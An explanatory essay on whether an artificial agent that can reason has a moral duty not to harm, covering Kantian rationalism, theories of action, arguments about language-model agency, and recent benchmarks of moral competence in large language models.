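# Whether an Artificial Agent That Can Think Has a Moral Duty Not to Harm

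## What the question asks

Philosophers use the term *moral agent* for a being that can have moral duties and act for moral reasons. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Storms and stones are not moral agents, and on most views neither are lions or newborn babies. Since at least the early 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine could be a moral agent. One version of the dispute is about whether an artificial system would have a moral duty not to harm others if it could think, or whether it would also need something more, such as free will, feeling or consciousness. Rationalists in ethics, who draw on Immanuel Kant, expect moral duty to depend mainly on reason, while sentimentalists, who draw on David Hume, look to emotion. The dispute concerns the duties an artificial agent might have to others, which is a separate matter from the duties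 others might have to it.

### The two-route case

A delivery robot that can think is taking an ordinary parcel across town. It can take a short route, on which it will injure a bystander, or a longer one, on which it will injure nobody, and it knows this. Nothing serious depends on when the parcel arrives, and the bystander poses no threat to anyone. Does the robot itself do wrong if it takes the short route?

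The robot example is adapted from Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), in which a man called Aleks is choosing a path home. Semler uses the example to distinguish the ability to notice that someone will get hurt from the ability to treat that fact as a reason against the shorter path, since a person could have either one without the other.

The word "itself" limits the question to whether the robot did something wrong. The injury is bad, but bad outcomes do not always involve wrongdoing. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who slips on a patch of ice and hurts their back. It would have been better had this not happened, but the ice has done nothing wrong. Somebody else may also be at fault, perhaps the firm that sent the robot out, but that would not show whether the robot did wrong. In another of Semler's examples, a bank manager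 puts a giraffe in charge of security, and only the manager has done something wrong. The remaining question is whether the robot on the short route resembles Aleks or the giraffe.

An artificial agent that can think is no longer a remote possibility. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents for long stretches, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and have proved famous mathematical conjectures. Whether any of this is the kind of thinking that could give an agent duties is still disputed. Semler argued in January 2025 that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and so, strictly speaking, did not act.

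### Two kinds of reasoning

"Think" is too vague a word for this argument. *Instrumental reasoning* is working out how to achieve goals without questioning them. A robot with only this ability can compare the two routes for speed. It may even avoid the short one if it works out that an injury would bring the police and delay the parcel, but only while it expects those consequences. *Reflective reasoning* is asking whether one's goals and motives are good reasons to act, and being able to change what one does in light of the answer. A robot that reasons reflectively can ask whether saving a few minutes is a good enough reason to injure someone, and take the longer route because it decides that it is not. It is asking about *normative reasons*, which are considerations that count in favour of an act whether or not they motivate anyone. If the bystander's injury gives the robot a normative reason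 to take the longer route, the robot has that reason even if it ignores the injury.

The question is mainly about reflective reasoning, because if instrumental reasoning were enough, a duty not to harm might fall on any software that can plan a route. But philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent has to reflect. *Moral Agency* (Nailer 2022) distinguishes being motivated by moral reasons from being guided by them. Guidance requires an agent to represent those reasons to itself and to have beliefs about which actions are desirable. This is close to reflective reasoning, and in Nailer's reading of developmental psychology it appears in children no earlier than about three and a half. Yet Nailer counts a child of about eighteen months as a moral agent in a basic sense, because the child can have desires about what goes on in other people's minds. Nailer also makes this basic agency a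 precondition of the reflective kind. On this view, a superb reasoner with no desires about anyone else's mental states would not be a moral agent at either level, so reasoning alone could not give it a duty not to harm.

### Agents, patients and the duty not to harm

The bystander in this case is a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties itself. An adult bystander is also a moral agent, while a baby is only a moral patient.

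It is less clear whether there could be a moral agent that nobody can wrong. Haksar (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral agents*, which calls moral patients "moral recipients", doubts it, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler sees no obvious reason to exclude the possibility and warns against assuming the answer. If only beings with feelings can be wronged, and only beings that can be wronged have duties, then a robot without feelings has no duties, however well it reasons. Both assumptions need arguments, and the second is easy to make without noticing.

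The *duty not to harm* is a moral requirement not to make others worse off without adequate justification. The most common justification, which Väyrynen mentions in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, is self-defence against an attacker. The two-route case includes no such justification, so the only thing in doubt is whether the robot has the duty.

Some statements of the duty are narrower. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* takes as basic the principle that it is wrong to cause harm to human beings intentionally unless they have done some wrong that would warrant it. But the robot aims to deliver quickly, and it foresees and accepts the injury without aiming at it. A strict reader could say that Himma's principle, as worded, does not cover the short route. The broader definition covers it because it requires only that someone end up worse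 off without a good enough justification.

### What "moral agent" can mean

Definitions of "moral agent" tend to combine several conditions. In Haksar's entry, a moral agent must answer morally for some of what it does, and it has duties and is "therefore" open to praise and blame. This inference is substantive, because having a duty and being open to blame seem to be different facts about a person. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Semler quotes, starts with skill and says that a moral agent can to a significant extent "act effectively and competently in moral matters". Watson adds that moral agents are autonomous and accountable. Semler objects that this leaves unclear whether autonomy and accountability are means to competence or belong to moral agency in their own right.

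The same robot can meet one definition and fail the other. Imagine a robot that recognises harms more reliably than most people do and always picks the route on which nobody gets hurt, but that it would make no sense to blame for anything. It does well on Watson's test of competence. It fails Haksar's definition, because if anything with duties is open to blame, then a robot that isn't open to blame has no duties. A careless adult with a poor grasp of right and wrong does badly on Watson's test but still has moral duties. Semler counts eight senses of the term, including having moral obligations, being autonomous and being answerable to others. The definition at the start of this section, on which a moral agent can have duties and act for moral reasons, doesn't require moral skill or openness to blame, so whether an agent has either is a further question.

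### Bound, compliant, blameworthy

A thinking robot is *bound* if it has the duty not to harm. It is *compliant* if it does what the duty requires, and *blameworthy* if others may fairly blame it when it does not. People who ask whether intelligent machines would be moral often confuse these three properties, so they can mistake an argument that a robot has one for an argument that it has another.

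An agent can have a duty and still violate it, as human wrongdoers do. Proving that thinking machines have a duty not to harm would therefore not assure the bystander that the robot will go the long way round. Things also often behave as a duty would require without having one, such as a lift door that reopens when it touches an arm. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only because sharing gets him playmates, and who would stop if refusing got him more playtime. He behaves well, but not for moral reasons. Machine ethics, the effort to build moral behaviour into machines, often aims only at compliance. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of its best-known proponents, want systems that can operate as if they were moral agents and, according to Semler, are not concerned with whether the systems really are. Engineers could fully achieve this without settling whether the systems have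 a duty.

The disagreement is over whether an agent can have moral duties without being open to blame. Himma holds that it cannot, because anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them. Himma presents this as a comparatively uncontroversial point about what the words mean. Himma also thinks that praise and censure make sense only as responses to conscious beings, which can feel pride or shame. Together, these claims imply that a robot without consciousness has no duty to spare the bystander, however well it reasons.

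There is some evidence that an agent can have a duty without being responsible for breaching it. Haksar, despite the "therefore", points out that we tell a child of two that it ought not to kill, yet nobody thinks the child deserves to suffer for its wrongs as Stalin might. One could reply that this "ought" only serves to teach the child, who has no duty yet. Semler would accept that toddlers have no duty, because they lack moral concepts. The reply looks weak for older children, because two adults can agree that a girl was wrong to punch her classmate even when she is not there to be taught. Semler adds that a man coerced into stealing a colleague's dog is not responsible but still did wrong. That example is less convincing than the one about the girl, because a serious enough threat might make taking the dog permissible, in which case the man did nothing wrong.

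These cases show that "has a duty" and "is open to blame" are not tied together by meaning alone, since we can describe someone as having done wrong without being to blame and understand what we have said. They do not show that a being that could *never* be blameworthy could have a duty, because the girl will grow up and the thief is an ordinary adult in a difficult situation. Semler extends the point from single acts to a whole class of agents, arguing that denying it would make a more sophisticated capacity (for responsibility) a condition of a simpler one (for acting wrongly). That is plausible, though a critic could answer that the simpler capacity exists only as part of the more sophisticated one.

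### Ground and enabling condition

The word "ground" is also ambiguous in the question whether reason alone grounds the duty. When someone strikes a dry match, the striking causes the flame. The match would not have lit if it had been wet, but its dryness only enables the striking to cause the flame. Väyrynen, in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, follows the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in finding the same structure in ethics. Suppose I ought to rake the leaves because I promised to. If someone had tricked me into promising, the promise might give me no reason at all. The absence of fraud enables the promise to be the reason, but it is not itself *why* I ought to rake the leaves.

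Väyrynen treats an agent's abilities in the same way. If I ought to help someone, I must be able to, but my ability to help is normally not one of the reasons why I ought to. Otherwise every duty would have a reason in common, the agent's ability to do what the duty requires. Worse, my ability to commit an atrocity would be some reason to commit it.

In what follows, a *ground* is what makes an act wrong, and an *enabling condition* is what an agent must be like for the duty to apply to it. Väyrynen uses "enabling condition" more broadly, to include circumstances such as the absence of fraud. His point concerns the ability to do a particular thing, but it seems natural to extend it to the ability to reason. The short route is wrong because it will injure the bystander. The robot's ability to think explains why that injury counts against what the robot does, when it would not count against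 what a patch of ice does.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, reject this distinction and hold that enablers are part of the complete reason. Even on their view, one can ask whether an agent's reasoning supplies the whole reason or only part of it. A rationalist may insist that it supplies the whole, because the robot's own reasoning commits it to a principle that the short route violates, and the wrongness consists in that violation. So the claim that reason alone grounds the duty not to harm has two readings.

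1. *The strong reading.* Reason alone is the ground of the duty. What makes it wrong for a reasoning agent to harm others is that harming them violates requirements that come with being a reasoning agent. The argument needs no separate moral premise about the value of those others.
2. *The weak reading.* Reason alone is the enabling condition of the duty. What makes the act wrong is the harm to the victim, and the duty applies to every agent that can reason reflectively, whether or not it also has feelings, consciousness or any further kind of free will.

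Both readings imply that it is wrong for a reflective robot to take the short route, but they face different objections. Suppose an agent reasons flawlessly and does not care at all about the bystander. A defender of the strong reading has to show that this agent has made a mistake in its reasoning, or that no such agent could exist. The weak reading can accept that such an agent is possible, because it holds that the agent has the duty and fails to comply with it, as many people do.

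The weak reading faces a problem if reflective reasoning is only one of several enabling conditions. Himma requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and thinks it reasonable to hold that both presuppose consciousness. Semler rejects the consciousness requirement but still requires moral concepts, which some reflective reasoners might lack. The weak reading also assumes that harming people is wrong. A robot that asked why the bystander's injury should matter to it would learn only that the duty applies to it, not where the duty comes from.

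## From thinking to acting for reasons

The kind of thinking an agent can do may affect whether it can have a duty not to harm. People use "thinking" for anything from adding up distances to regretting a choice, and these probably don't all matter equally to duty. The abilities can be roughly ordered, with each building on the ones before it.

1. *Computing an answer.* A route calculator takes a map and two addresses and returns the shorter path. A delivery robot that could do only this would return the short route, and the bystander would make no difference unless someone had entered pedestrians on the map.
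2. *Pursuing a goal.* A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, correcting its course as conditions change. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat this as agency in its most basic form. A robot of this kind would steer round a fallen bin and carry on towards the address. To such a robot the bystander is at most another obstacle.
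3. *Planning with beliefs and intentions.* A bear that steals food from campers, another of the examples in Formosa and colleagues, has a purpose and some picture of where the food is, yet hardly anyone thinks that it does wrong. A planning robot believes that the short route will injure the bystander and intends to be quick. It goes the short way, because the injury will not slow it down.
4. *Recognising a consideration as a reason.* Someone who leaves a party because of an early train counts the train in favour of leaving, and would stop counting it if the railway cancelled the service. In the same way, the robot could count the minutes saved in favour of the short route, and discount them on learning that the recipient is out until evening. It might still not count the injury against that route.
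5. *Weighing moral reasons and acting on the result.* A commuter sees a lost child, compares the child's distress with the cost of being late, and stops. The robot counts the injury against the short route, finds that a few minutes do not outweigh it, and for that reason goes the long way round.

Instrumental reasoning extends as far as planning, and reflective reasoning begins with recognising reasons. Semler draws the line in the same place, between noticing that someone will get hurt and treating that as a reason. Nailer considers desires about other minds a precondition of reflective moral agency, and so would dispute this order and place them somewhere below the top.

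### Acts, and acts for a reason

The standard theory of action, which owes its modern form to the philosopher Donald Davidson, defines an act as an event that an agent's mental states cause in the right way. When I raise my arm to catch a waiter's eye, my wish for his attention and my belief that a raised arm will get it cause the movement. If a spasm lifts my arm, I have not acted. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and who finds the thought so unnerving that he loosens his grip. His wish causes the fall, but he does not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain what is wrong with the way the wish causes the fall.

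On this theory, a robot that only computes does not act when it takes the short route, any more than a patch of ice acts when someone slips on it. Neither does a robot that corrects its course without beliefs or desires. The question of whether the robot *did* wrong arises only once it can plan.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) includes a similar causal condition in its account of free will. A free agent has beliefs and desires, can sometimes take more than one course of action, and controls what it does in the sense that its beliefs and desires make the difference to which course it takes. A sleepwalker who causes an accident fails this test. A planning robot might well pass, since it can take either route, and its goal and its representation of the streets determine which one it takes. If so, the robot could have this kind of free will and still treat the bystander's injury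 as irrelevant, so adding free will to planning would not be enough to make it act for moral reasons.

Such a robot lacks *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who gave the idea its best-known form in 1998, apply it to the process that produces an agent's actions, and they do not require that process to be free of prior causes. Suppose the robot takes the longer route. To find out whether it did so to avoid injuring the bystander, we would have to vary the case. If a cardboard cut-out replaces the bystander, the robot should take the short route. If the bystander puts on a red coat, nothing should change. If the parcel holds medicine that a patient needs within minutes, and the injury would be a scratch, the robot should at least hesitate. A robot that took the longer route because its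 map wrongly showed the street as closed would do the same in all three cases. It would have made the right choice, but not because of the bystander. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, makes an adequate response to moral reasons one of two conditions of moral agency and describes it as universally agreed. The second, the capacity to be responsible, is more controversial.

### The case against present language models

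Large language models, which developers train to continue text and then turn into chatbots and agents, are the obvious candidates for artificial agents that act for reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from three general premises that no such system acts for reasons.

The first is that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", meaning that an agent's acts express a stance it can justify, answer for or take back. A person who deliberately deceives someone has taken such a stance, while a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has not.

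The second is that this kind of agency needs two things, intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for being about something, as a thought can be about a dog. A state's intentionality is *intrinsic* if the state means something to whoever is in it, and *derived* if the meaning comes from other people's interpretation. If I think there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about a dog for me, and I am mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room is broken rather than mistaken, because only its makers and users take the reading to be about temperature. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own. For example, someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise breaking it as their own failure.

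The third premise is that agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires. Having free will in this sense means acting for reasons and owning one's acts, and unpredictability is irrelevant to it.

Keshet then adds the factual premise that language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, and concludes that they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. Keshet supports this premise partly by arguing that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, so its symbols connect only with other symbols and not with things like dogs or yards. Models that also take in images do better, though Keshet thinks text still dominates what they produce. Keshet also argues that a model has no single point of view from which to endorse or disown its output. It may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and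 defend breaking them in the next, and it can neither reconcile the two positions nor treat either as binding.

The remaining ground gives the paper its title. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the program usually picks one by a weighted random draw. The same robot, given the same instructions, might therefore take the short route on Monday and the long one on Tuesday. Keshet argues that this variation is not evidence of choice, because randomness makes the robot's behavior less determined without making the robot its author. This seems right, since a person who settled everything by rolling dice would be no freer for it. But the reply only removes a bad argument for machine choice. Keshet would still deny that the system chooses if the program took the most probable word every time, so the case against machine choice depends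 on meaning and ownership.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It describes a model that learns to predict human text and never trains on its own output. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a further phase, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's responses and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind rated highly. This does not show that the model grasps anything, but it is no longer accurate to say that the model only learned which words follow which.

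Worries about borrowed meaning are older than language models. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own to act on. She still counted them as moral entities, because designers build purposes into them and users put those purposes to work, which makes the systems part of human moral action in a way that a falling rock is not. On her view, the robot on the short route carries out what its designers and the firm that sent it intended. John Searle had made a related point in 1980, in a passage that Gudmunsen quotes. He argued that if a computer's states seem to be about anything, that is only because its programmers and users take them that way. He still expected that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think, and denied only that running a program could be enough by itself.

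Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that an AI agent may come up with sub-goals nobody foresaw, but that these have a point only because of the aim a person gave it. Similarly, running past a defender has a point only within a game of football.

### Functionalist and interpretationist replies

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right organisation has the state, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching human inputs and outputs would not make a system's states mean anything to it. Most functionalists could agree, because they care about the organisation that links inputs to outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that gives some evidence about this organisation. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling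 it the rules or that there was a board. A second program, trained to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers altered this internal picture of the board, the model's behaviour changed with it.

This result seems to weaken the thermometer comparison. A thermometer's makers decided what its marks would stand for, but researchers had to discover that a pattern of activity in the Othello model, to which nobody had assigned a meaning, stood for a black piece on a particular square. Keshet could still insist that the pattern means nothing *to the model*, and Freire and colleagues warn that a system can track a feature of the world without understanding it. But this objection needs an account of what "meaning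 to the model" adds to standing for something. If it adds a further causal role, experiments could look for it. If it adds experience, the objection becomes an argument that moral agents must be conscious, and needs to be defended as one.

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, as it does for a chess program that "wants" to protect its queen. Keshet objects that this shows only that we find it convenient to talk this way. Such talk can mislead. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues recount, people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described chases, fights and escapes. List's version is more careful. It treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.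 The moving shapes are not a counterexample to this view, because we can explain their movements completely without beliefs or desires. And if having mindless parts ruled out agency, we would not be agents either, since each of our cells is as mindless as a circuit.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether the models' tendencies to act are stable enough for us to credit them with desires and intentions. This falls short of showing that the models plan in the full sense. Further evidence could close the gap, because researchers can test whether a model's output is steady enough to count as the pursuit of a goal.

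### "It was trained to"

Suppose that the robot takes the longer route and its makers explain that they trained it not to injure people. Their explanation can be true even if the robot's own reason was that the shorter route might injure someone. Similarly, a woman whose parents taught her to help strangers stops beside a man who has collapsed. She stops because he has collapsed, and her upbringing explains why that moves her. Whether the robot is like her depends on whether its training made it respond to the risk of injury as the facts change or merely gave it a habit of avoiding one street.

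Formosa and colleagues see a deeper difference. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because developers impose values on the systems and the systems cannot critically revise them. The inability to revise values matters more than the imposition, since all of us get our first values from other people. An adult, unlike a well-drilled child, can ask whether those values are any good. A system that could do the same would no longer fit the comparison, and Formosa and colleagues do not rule out a limited form of moral agency in future machines.

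Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom Gudmunsen quotes, argue that a robot might have every capacity of a moral agent and still not be responsible, because engineering a character is too close to manipulating one. Gudmunsen thinks this goes too far. Design undermines an agent's autonomy only when the designer's own actions are the causal source of what the agent does. An impersonal process such as evolution doesn't undermine it in this way, even if a designer started the process. It is hard to say where trained networks fall, since developers choose the data and decide what to reward, but nobody writes the billions of numerical settings that training produces. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial system so far has been both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. For example, a machine might respond to moral reasons by deferring to other people's moral judgement, but then it would not be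 responsible for what it did.

Both of these arguments about origins concern responsibility. Someone whose character was produced by manipulation may deserve no blame, but may still avoid the street because they see that a bystander would get hurt. The robot's training is therefore better grounds for not blaming it than for denying that it acts for reasons.

### Testing for moral competence

Language models now give moral advice that people like. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates the best systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May mentions studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, but he does not think this shows moral understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language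 models* (*Nature*, 2026), which May wrote with Haas and others, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A robot that goes the long way because of an error in its map shows moral performance without moral competence.

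The main obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may have absorbed the standard dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so a good answer may only repeat that material. According to UAB Reporter, they propose using cases that no model could have met, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also vary the wording and format of each case and change its details, including some that matter morally and some that do not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. This is the same method as replacing the bystander with a cardboard cut-out or a person in a red coat.

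Earlier results had suggested that models would struggle. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from previous research, the models' ratings moved further from those of human participants, by an amount that varied between models. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had partly been recalling the originals. Many tests are also too easy in one respect, because they spell out the morally important features and the model doesn't have to recognise them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise researchers for relying on such ready-made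 scenarios and for marking the verdict while neglecting the reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar repeat the second criticism in *Beyond Verdicts*.

Researchers who use one language model to judge the moral sensitivity of another's reasoning have to assume that the judge has the ability they are testing for. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this assumption by checking only whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features when irrelevant details change.

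The most detailed of these experiments is by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, who put nine models into three scripted jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, and its instructions are to wait for legal review. Another agent has to decide whether to sell a dearer smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer, and the third whether to answer a bank customer's question about data or merely link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran 10,500 trials per model. They scored four things:

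- whether the verdict stays the same under rewording;
- whether it moves in one direction, if it moves at all, as the stakes rise;
- whether it is better than a coin toss;
- whether the model takes the obviously better option once everyone affected and everyone in authority agrees on it.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four, so that a zero on any one gives zero overall.

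No model did well throughout. Rewording alone moved one model's rate of choosing an option by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine moved by more than 50 points in at least one case. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak scenario and 0.36 on the bank scenario. Still, the models usually responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of trials when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it came to half the customer's monthly pension. So the models often respond to both relevant considerations and irrelevant differences. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may have a settled policy that the wording distorts, or may have nothing more settled than these varying responses. Three scripted scenarios cannot show which explanation is right, and the nine models are not the strongest of late 2026.

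Passing this test would show less than the word "competence" suggests. A robot that always took the short route, however bad the injury, would get full marks for stability, decisiveness and not wavering as the stakes rose. It would lose marks only when everyone concerned had agreed on the longer route. Libert and colleagues intend their conditions as a minimum that any coherent set of values must meet, whether good or bad. Passing the tests that Haas and colleagues propose would show more, because it would be evidence that a model's answers depend on the morally relevant facts. May doubts that current systems would pass but thinks that future ones might. Even then, a robot might correctly explain why it should take the longer route and still take the short one. As Freire and colleagues point out, judging well is not the same as acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's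 conduct.

### Agency as a standing

Some philosophers think no test of abilities could settle the matter. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Robert Brandom's idea that to make a claim or a promise is to take up a position in a social practice, in which others can challenge you, hold you to what you said and penalise you for failing. When a person talks with a language model, only the person occupies such a position, because the person judges whether the output is correct and is held to account by other people for relying on it. On this view, agency is a standing that people confer on one another rather than an internal property of a system, so neither greater capability nor a perfect score on a moral test would make a system an agent. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice.

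If duties depend on standing, a robot could reason as well as any human and have no duty to the bystander until people began to hold it to account. But communities have often refused this standing to people who plainly had duties. A traveller might arrive among strangers who regard her as an animal and neither argue with her nor blame her. She would still do wrong if she injured one of them for convenience. The natural explanation is that she can understand why she should not, and that people *ought* to hold one another to account because they can understand such things. A defender of the social view could reply that the traveller learned at home to give and ask for reasons, and that nobody could learn this alone. That may be true, but it concerns how agents come to recognise reasons, not whether their duties depend on standing. Language models learn from an enormous record of people giving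 reasons to one another, and the tests of competence are meant to determine whether they thereby learn the practice or only its vocabulary.

### Which rungs the arguments need

Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth each argue that reason alone binds an agent. They start with an agent that recognises reasons for its own choices, though they describe this agent differently. Gewirth assumes the least about the agent, only that it acts for purposes and regards them as good. An argument of this kind cannot assume that the agent already weighs moral reasons, because it has to show that anyone who recognises reasons at all is committed to counting other people's injuries among them. It must still assume more than an ability to plan, because an agent that never takes anything to be worth doing has made no judgement for the argument to start from.

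The weak reading, on which the harm makes the act wrong and reasoning only brings the agent under the duty, requires more of the agent. The robot must be able to see the bystander's injury as a reason, since otherwise the duty would require a response it could never give. But it only has to be *able* to weigh that reason and act on the result. If only agents that actually did so had duties, nobody could breach one, and a robot could escape the duty not to harm by ignoring it.

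## Kant's argument that every rational being is bound

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a single principle of reason, the *categorical imperative*, binds every being that can reason about what to do. An imperative is a command to an agent that could follow it but might not. A *hypothetical* imperative applies only to an agent that has adopted a certain end. For example, if a robot is to make a delivery by noon, it ought to leave by eleven. A *categorical* imperative applies to an agent simply because it has a rational will, so the agent cannot escape it by giving up an end. If Kant is right, a robot with such a will has a *categorical duty*, one that holds whatever the robot wants. *Moral rationalism* is the wider view that moral requirements are requirements of reason and that any fully rational agent is subject to them.

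### From a rational will to the moral law

Kant makes this argument in the second and third chapters of the *Groundwork*. The six-step outline below largely follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*.

1. *A rational being acts on its idea of laws.* A stone falls in accordance with a law of nature but has no idea of that law. A rational being can act on a principle that it has in mind, such as "keep your promises", and Kant calls this capacity a will.
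2. *It must regard itself as free when it acts.* Someone choosing between two routes cannot sit back and wait to see what their brain chemistry does. They have to look for the choice that their reasons support. Kant puts this by saying that a rational will acts "under the Idea" of freedom. He does not mean that it believes it is free or feels free, since a convinced determinist has to deliberate like everyone else.
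3. *A free will still has a law.* To will something is to be a cause, and Kant agreed with Hume that causes involve regularities. A will with no law at all would be mere chance.
4. *That law cannot come from outside the will.* If an urge, a law of psychology or another person's order settled what the agent did, its own reasoning did not settle it. A free will must therefore give itself its law. Kant calls this *autonomy*, from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and its opposite *heteronomy*.
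5. *So its law is the categorical imperative.* A law that borrows nothing from any particular desire has only its form left, which is that it is valid for every rational will. To follow it is to act only on principles that one could will everyone to act on.
6. *The law therefore holds for all rational beings.* Nothing in the argument mentions human biology or human wants.

Kant meant "every rational being" literally, and he included God and angels. A modern follower, Kendy Hess, extends Kantian agency to corporations. Kant never considered thinking machines, but his argument doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. A robot that only plans its route has a goal but no principles, while one that reasons reflectively seems to be the kind of agent Kant had in mind.

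The weakest step in the argument is from autonomy to the categorical imperative. Even if a free will must conform to whatever laws are valid for every rational will, it does not follow that it must test its own policies by asking whether everyone could act on them. Perhaps the only such law is to take the necessary means to one's ends. A robot that followed this law would be obeying only reason, and it would take the short route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators have long noticed this gap, but Kant apparently did not.

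Kant was troubled that the argument shows only that an agent has to deliberate as if it were free, which doesn't prove that it is free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he reversed the argument, starting from our awareness that the moral law binds us, which he called a "fact of reason", and inferring from it that we are free. His example is a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he is aware that he ought to.

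This is persuasive to anyone who shares the man's awareness, and Kant seems to have been writing for such people rather than for sceptics. But it gives an agent without that awareness no reason to acquire it. If a robot asked why the bystander's injury should count against the short route, Kant could answer only that the robot already knows. But the robot may not know, in which case the fact of reason is not a fact about the robot, and an argument meant to cover every rational being does not cover this one.

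### The short route as a universal law

Suppose we grant Kant the categorical imperative anyway. He states it in several versions. Under the first, an agent may act only on a *maxim* that it could also will as a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C to achieve E". On the usual reconstruction, the agent states its maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, and checks whether such a world is conceivable. If so, the agent checks whether it could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

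Kant's best example is the lying promise. Someone who needs money plans to borrow it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get money by making them. The liar's plan depends on a practice that could not exist if everyone acted on the plan. Kant concludes that the liar has a *perfect* duty not to make the promise, meaning a duty that allows no exceptions for convenience.

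The robot's maxim might be "I will take the shorter route, injuring anyone in the way, to save a few minutes". A world where everyone acted on this maxim would be brutal but not contradictory. Lying works only if people trust one another, but a heavy robot can break someone's leg whether they trust it or not. A defender of Kant could reply that the streets would become so dangerous that nobody would save any time on them. But whether that happened would depend on how crowded the streets were, and injuring this bystander is surely wrong however crowded they are.

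So the derivation has to rely on what the agent could rationally will. Kant holds that human beings necessarily will their own happiness, so a human courier cannot also will a world in which other couriers run him down. A robot may have no happiness to lose, but it has a parcel to deliver and would not want other machines to smash it for the sake of their own deliveries. If it has thick enough armour, though, it might gain more time from the universal law than it lost. It could then consistently will that law, and the short route would be permissible for the armoured robot but wrong for the fragile one. That is a strange result for a duty that is supposed to hold whatever the agent is like or wants.

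A Kantian could insist that the robot must consider what any rational being could will, including the bystander. This gives the right answer, but it assumes that the robot already has a reason to take up the bystander's point of view, which the argument was meant to establish.

Even for the human courier, the argument gives too weak a duty. When a maxim is conceivable as a universal law but nobody could rationally will it, Kant says that we have only an *imperfect* duty, such as the duty to help others sometimes and to some extent. Nobody thinks that the duty not to run people down is limited in this way.

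The result of Kant's test also depends on how the maxim is described. If the robot's maxim is "take the shortest route to the address", it passes easily because it leaves out the bystander. Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Dancy both objected that Kant doesn't explain how to write the maxims we are supposed to test. Sanwoolu (2025) illustrates this with a case of Dancy's. Causing someone pain is wrong unless it is a lawful punishment, but even then it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. Testing only the maxim "cause pain" would leave out the punishment and the person's innocence, which both affect whether the act is wrong.

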